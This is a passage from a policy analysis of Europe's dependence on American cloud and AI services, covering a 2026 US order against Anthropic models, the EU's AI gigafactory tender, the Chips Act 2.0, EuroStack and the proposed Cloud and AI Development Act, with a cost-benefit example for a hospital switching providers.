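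The evidence on motive mostly suggests that the order was not aimed at Europe. It also cut off Americans' access, and US officials told Anthropic that they would lift it once the company had dealt with the security concerns. They did not ask Brussels to change a law. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that some observers suspected a different motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Europe would not have been the target in that case either.

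However, commercial self-interest is a weaker safeguard than Reiners suggests. Cutting off all of Europe would be ruinous for American companies, but disconnecting one prosecutor costs Microsoft almost nothing. Lock-in also delays the loss of customers. CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions* says that losing European customers could hurt American suppliers over time, but notes that the EU lacks substitutes for core technologies. And an official worried about hackers or China may not consider exports at all.

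In the insurance calculation, *p* is the yearly chance of a serious disruption, whether or not it is deliberate, because the customer loses service either way. The cases since January 2025 suggest a fairly high chance of narrow or brief disruptions that do modest harm. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a long cloud shutdown, which would do the most damage, because none of them resembles one. Rudolph, a former White House cybersecurity official, concludes that a president could impose such a shutdown, at least in the short term, but that this is very unlikely.

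ECFR imagined a scenario close to that worst case. In it, Trump issues an executive order in November 2026 that cites European digital rules as a threat and allows the president to restrict foreigners' access to cloud and AI services. In early 2027, Washington sanctions Romanian prosecutors, who lose their email and cloud accounts. Washington then uses licences for AI chips as leverage, and the EU's gigafactories have to wait for their processors.

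The real cut-off came five months before that date and had little in common with the imagined one. It covered two models from one company, lasted 18 days and came with no demand on Europe. Parts of the scenario have precedents. What happens to the Romanian prosecutors resembles what happened to Khan, and the Biden administration had already tried to ration chips. ECFR added a president who deliberately combines these powers to change European law. The June order is evidence that Washington can withdraw an AI model within hours, but it does little to support the idea of such a plan.

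In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and AI models. Reiners reports that the EU received no such guarantee, even informally, and that US controls on frontier models have tightened since. Yet the Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips, provided it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials have called that promise "ironclad".

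The refusal leaves European buyers relying on American restraint. It does not prove that Washington plans to use its power, since governments like to keep their options open. A promise would only partly solve the problem, because a later president could break it, though doing so openly would damage diplomatic relations.

### ASML as a means of retaliation

Europe could threaten to retaliate. The EU's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to answer economic pressure with export controls, bans on services or exclusion from public contracts. Rudolph notes that using it requires the support of 55% of member states rather than all of them, and that the EU had never done so by August 2025. ASML's chip-printing machines are the obvious candidates for an export control.

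Such a ban would work slowly, because the machines TSMC has already installed would keep producing Nvidia's processors. American companies would feel the shortage only as TSMC failed to expand, perhaps years later and long after a cloud cut-off had damaged Europe. Refusing to service the installed machines would hurt sooner, but it would also reduce Europe's own supply of chips.

Washington could also respond, because ASML's machines contain American components and US export law can extend to foreign products that contain them. The Atlantic Council recounts that Washington has already pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end machines to China, despite ASML's opposition. ECFR considers European retaliation unlikely in any case, because Europe depends on the United States for its defence.

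ASML has been more useful in negotiation. France dropped its objections to Pax Silica after receiving informal assurances that membership would not oblige the EU to copy American chip export controls, including those on ASML's machines.

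## What the EU is doing to reduce the dependence, and at what cost

On 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington's order against Anthropic, the Commission presented a technological sovereignty package. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and the Chips Act 2.0, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy system (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). A separate programme is meant to produce the AI gigafactories. Premise 6, that European capacity would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost, may hold for some of these measures but not others, because they act on different layers.

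### AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC began by buying supercomputers for science. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, ranks among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC has since added 19 AI factories in 16 countries for €2.6 billion. These are supercomputing sites with services for AI developers, and they are small by industry standards. JUPITER, the strongest, is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip now used as a unit of AI computing power.

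In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these minimum sizes and maximum EU contributions:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Computing power at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Computing power at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power supply at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
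| EU money already available, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money after 2027, per site | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU could contribute up to €5 billion to the AI gigafactories, and participating states must at least match its share. Private investors would provide another €20 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget.

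A private consortium builds the site, and the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time there for five years. None of the public money pays for construction directly. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so if the equipment cost €5 billion, the EU could buy up to €850 million of computing time. The real cost to taxpayers would be whatever they paid above the market price if researchers and public bodies used the time, or the whole sum if nobody did.

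The figure of 100,000 chips, which press reports often apply to every gigafactory, is the minimum for the three large sites only. It is counted in H100 equivalents, so the actual number could be much lower if a site uses newer chips. Even a site with a full 100,000 chips would be modest. At an assumed 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic has since overtaken it.

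The comparison looks no better in computing power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. All seven gigafactories together would have 600,000 at their minimum full size. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants them running within 18 months and expanded later. A large gigafactory would therefore reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in late 2028 at the earliest, four years after the first Colossus did. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they would get no extra EU funding for it.

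The gigafactories would give Europe more control over the cloud layer. A company under European control must lead each consortium, and the operator must keep its data and critical staff in the EU. The operator must also plan to run European-controlled software within four years of opening. But EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chip designs when they expand. Stan expects the processors to be American, so the dependence on foreign chips would remain.

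The tender also lets hyperscalers rent capacity as anchor customers without having to meet the main sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. This might matter less than it seems in an emergency, because if the US government ordered an American tenant to stop serving Europeans, the building and its operator would still be European, and the operator could perhaps rent the space to someone else. The harm would come before any emergency, if Microsoft used a subsidised European site to sell more of its own cloud services and made it harder for its customers to leave.

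The programme is also running late. EuroHPC moved its first deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because that report dates from 22 October and few companies submit a bid worth billions three weeks early. The next delay is better evidence of the programme's difficulties. EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their share, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December. Private companies have shown some interest. Nokia, Telia and three others announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in November, according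 to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

### From building models to using them

In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, called a European AI "essential for our future independence" and presented the gigafactories as places to train it. In her speech of 16 September 2026, she put using AI in industry ahead of building frontier models. Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, had given similar advice.

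One good reason for the change is that Europe would be competing to build frontier models with a fraction of the leaders' computing power. Another is that Draghi's evidence suggests slow adoption of technology has reduced Europe's growth more than the nationality of its suppliers has. A car parts maker that uses AI to find faults sooner becomes more productive regardless of who trained the model. For much of this work an open-weight model is good enough, and the manufacturer can keep a copy.

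But wider use also makes a cut-off more damaging. If the manufacturer builds its production line around a hosted American model, losing access would stop the factory, whereas before it would have inconvenienced a few office workers. Downloading an open-weight model avoids this only as long as developers, probably in China or the United States, keep publishing good ones. Europe might also lose the engineers who know how to train a large model, and it could not replace them quickly in a crisis.

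The new aim makes sense if companies adopt AI in a way that lets them switch models. The gigafactories could help with this. EuroHPC plans to take 40–50% of its first computing time as ready-made AI services, which may include open models that the operator hosts. A Frankfurt hospital that lost access to its American model could then use a model hosted at a gigafactory for its discharge letters. Running existing models for such customers is a more realistic use of 600,000 H100-equivalents than trying to match frontier companies that will have several times as many.

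### Chips Act 2.0 and EuroStack

The Chips Act 2.0 is meant to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry. Its predecessor aimed to roughly double Europe's share of world production, to 20% by 2030. As an example of the difficulty, Bria and colleagues cite Intel's delay of a €30 billion factory in Germany. Intel has since cancelled the factory, which would have cost about as much as all seven gigafactories. A higher share of world production would not necessarily reduce Europe's dependence on Nvidia, because a new factory might make chips for cars. The Act is unlikely to change where Europe gets its AI processors in the next several years.

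EuroStack is more ambitious. It would cover raw materials, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud services, software, data and AI. Besides the €300 billion of investment over ten years, Francesca Bria, who led the project, wants a European technology fund and mandatory "Made-in-Europe" standards, with public purchasing to create demand. The reasoning is that European providers stay small because large customers avoid small providers. Guaranteed public orders could help them grow, much as military and space contracts helped the early American chip industry.

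EuroStack would spend €30 billion a year across all layers, less than the roughly €40 billion a year that American providers invest in Europe in the cloud alone, according to Synergy. This supports Draghi's view that it is too late to challenge them in every area. Guaranteed orders can also protect a bad supplier, since a ministry that must buy European has little leverage over a provider whose service is slow. EuroStack would have a better chance if it concentrated its money on a few services that, once good enough, European buyers would choose without being required to.

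### The Cloud and AI Development Act

CADA would use public purchasing too, but more selectively. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The main requirements, as Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes them, are these:

| Level | Ownership | Operations | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any country | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Foreign-controlled providers must not have to report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
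| 2 | Any country, with safeguards against foreign access, sanctions and trade controls | Staff also in the EU; EU cloud certification | Full list of components; audits of foreign source code |
| 3 | EU, or a country the Commission has approved | | |
| 4 | EU only | Cybersecurity certificate of at least "high" level | Provider controls all components; no foreign control over their development |

American providers could probably meet level 1. The level's rule on security flaws seems aimed at China, where the law requires companies to report such flaws to the government.

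Level 2 is harder to judge because it depends on how strictly regulators read the requirement on sanctions. Under a strict reading, no hyperscaler could meet it, since American parent companies must obey sanctions orders. If regulators accept a separate European subsidiary and a promise to resist such orders in court, hyperscalers could qualify, but much of the risk would remain.

Level 3 excludes American companies unless the Commission makes an exception for the United States. To qualify for an exception, a country must have adequate data protection and a cloud market open to EU providers, and it must be unable to force cloud companies to disrupt their services. US sanctions powers make the last condition very difficult to meet. Level 4 allows no exceptions, and it might exclude even some European companies, because American firms lead the development of much of the software that European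 clouds run on. The level 4 test of foreign control concerns software, so even a level 4 cloud could depend on Nvidia's chips.

The proposal would require nearly every cloud provider selling to the public sector to meet level 1. For sensitive fields, including healthcare, energy, policing and defence, member states and EU institutions would assess the risks and decide whether a service needs a higher level. For example, Germany might require level 3 for patient records and level 1 for hospital canteen menus, while the Netherlands might require only level 2 for patient records. The Commission could later set the level for particular tasks, or require private companies in some sectors to make similar assessments.

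Public buyers would also have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European technology. The proposal's explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. That could win a European bidder a close contest, but it could not make up for a much worse or far more expensive service.

The proposal has drawn opposite criticisms. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, objects that it is discriminatory and could severely fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Levels 3 and 4 do treat companies differently based on who owns them, but ownership is relevant because it helps determine which government can give a company orders. The fragmentation objection is stronger, because a provider might face different demands for the same service in 27 countries.

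In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on foreign providers. In their view, it presents the dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem. Whether they are right depends largely on the national risk assessments. If governments put most services at levels 1 and 2, and regulators interpret the level 2 requirements loosely, ministries could keep their American suppliers by completing some extra paperwork.

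Another part of CADA could even help those suppliers. Every member state would have to create at least one zone where data centres get permits within 12 months. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, supports faster building but fears that a few large companies could crowd out smaller projects in these zones. Open Future notes that data centre operators already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose contracts bring a quicker return. More data centres in Europe would ease the shortage of computing power but might not put more of it under European control.

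CADA is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text before it can take effect. The European Parliament presented a report on it in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. The Commission has already bought European cloud services itself, but its four contracts from April are too small to show what a wholesale move would cost.

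### When a switch is worth its cost

The US Chamber of Commerce warns that sovereignty rules would bring higher prices and weaker services. Both are real costs, and a buyer can weigh them against the protection with a simpler form of the earlier insurance formula. If switching does not change *p*, the yearly chance of a cut-off, it pays when

*p × L > C*,

where *L* is the loss that the switch would avoid and *C* is its extra cost each year.

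The Frankfurt hospital's patient records can serve as an example, with illustrative numbers. A European cloud costs €300,000 a year more to run. Moving costs €2 million, or €200,000 a year over ten years, so *C* is €500,000. A month without the records would cost the hospital €30 million in cancelled operations and emergency work. The European cloud would avoid only €25 million of that, because some of the hospital's other software would still fail. The move breaks even if the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year, or once in fifty years on average. If higher prices or more frequent breakdowns added another €500,000 a year to the cost of the European service, the break-even chance would double to 4%.

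A cheaper option is for the hospital to stay with its American provider and keep a tested copy of the system ready on a European cloud for, say, €100,000 a year. If that would avoid €20 million of the loss from a cut-off, it breaks even when the annual chance of a cut-off is 0.5%. A full move would cost another €400,000 a year and avoid only another €5 million, so the extra spending breaks even at 8%. Comparing the full move only with doing nothing therefore makes it look better than it is. However, a standby copy does not stop American authorities from demanding the data, which might justify a full move for police files even when the cut-off risk alone does not.

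A hospital that rushes to leave an American cloud provider may expose a database to the internet or forget to close old accounts, and its technicians must protect both the old and new systems until the move is complete. Criminals often attack hospitals, whereas no European hospital has yet lost access to its cloud services because of an American order, so a rushed move could easily increase the total risk. Moving is usually safer and cheaper when the hospital is already replacing the system, because it would have to pay for much of the rewriting and testing anyway.

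A hospital doing this calculation alone will tend to buy too little protection. If only its own systems failed, it could send urgent patients to the hospital across town. A general cut-off would hit both at once, so the patients would have nowhere to go. The country would lose more than the total of what each hospital had expected to lose if it failed alone, which is a reason for governments to set a minimum level of protection for critical services.
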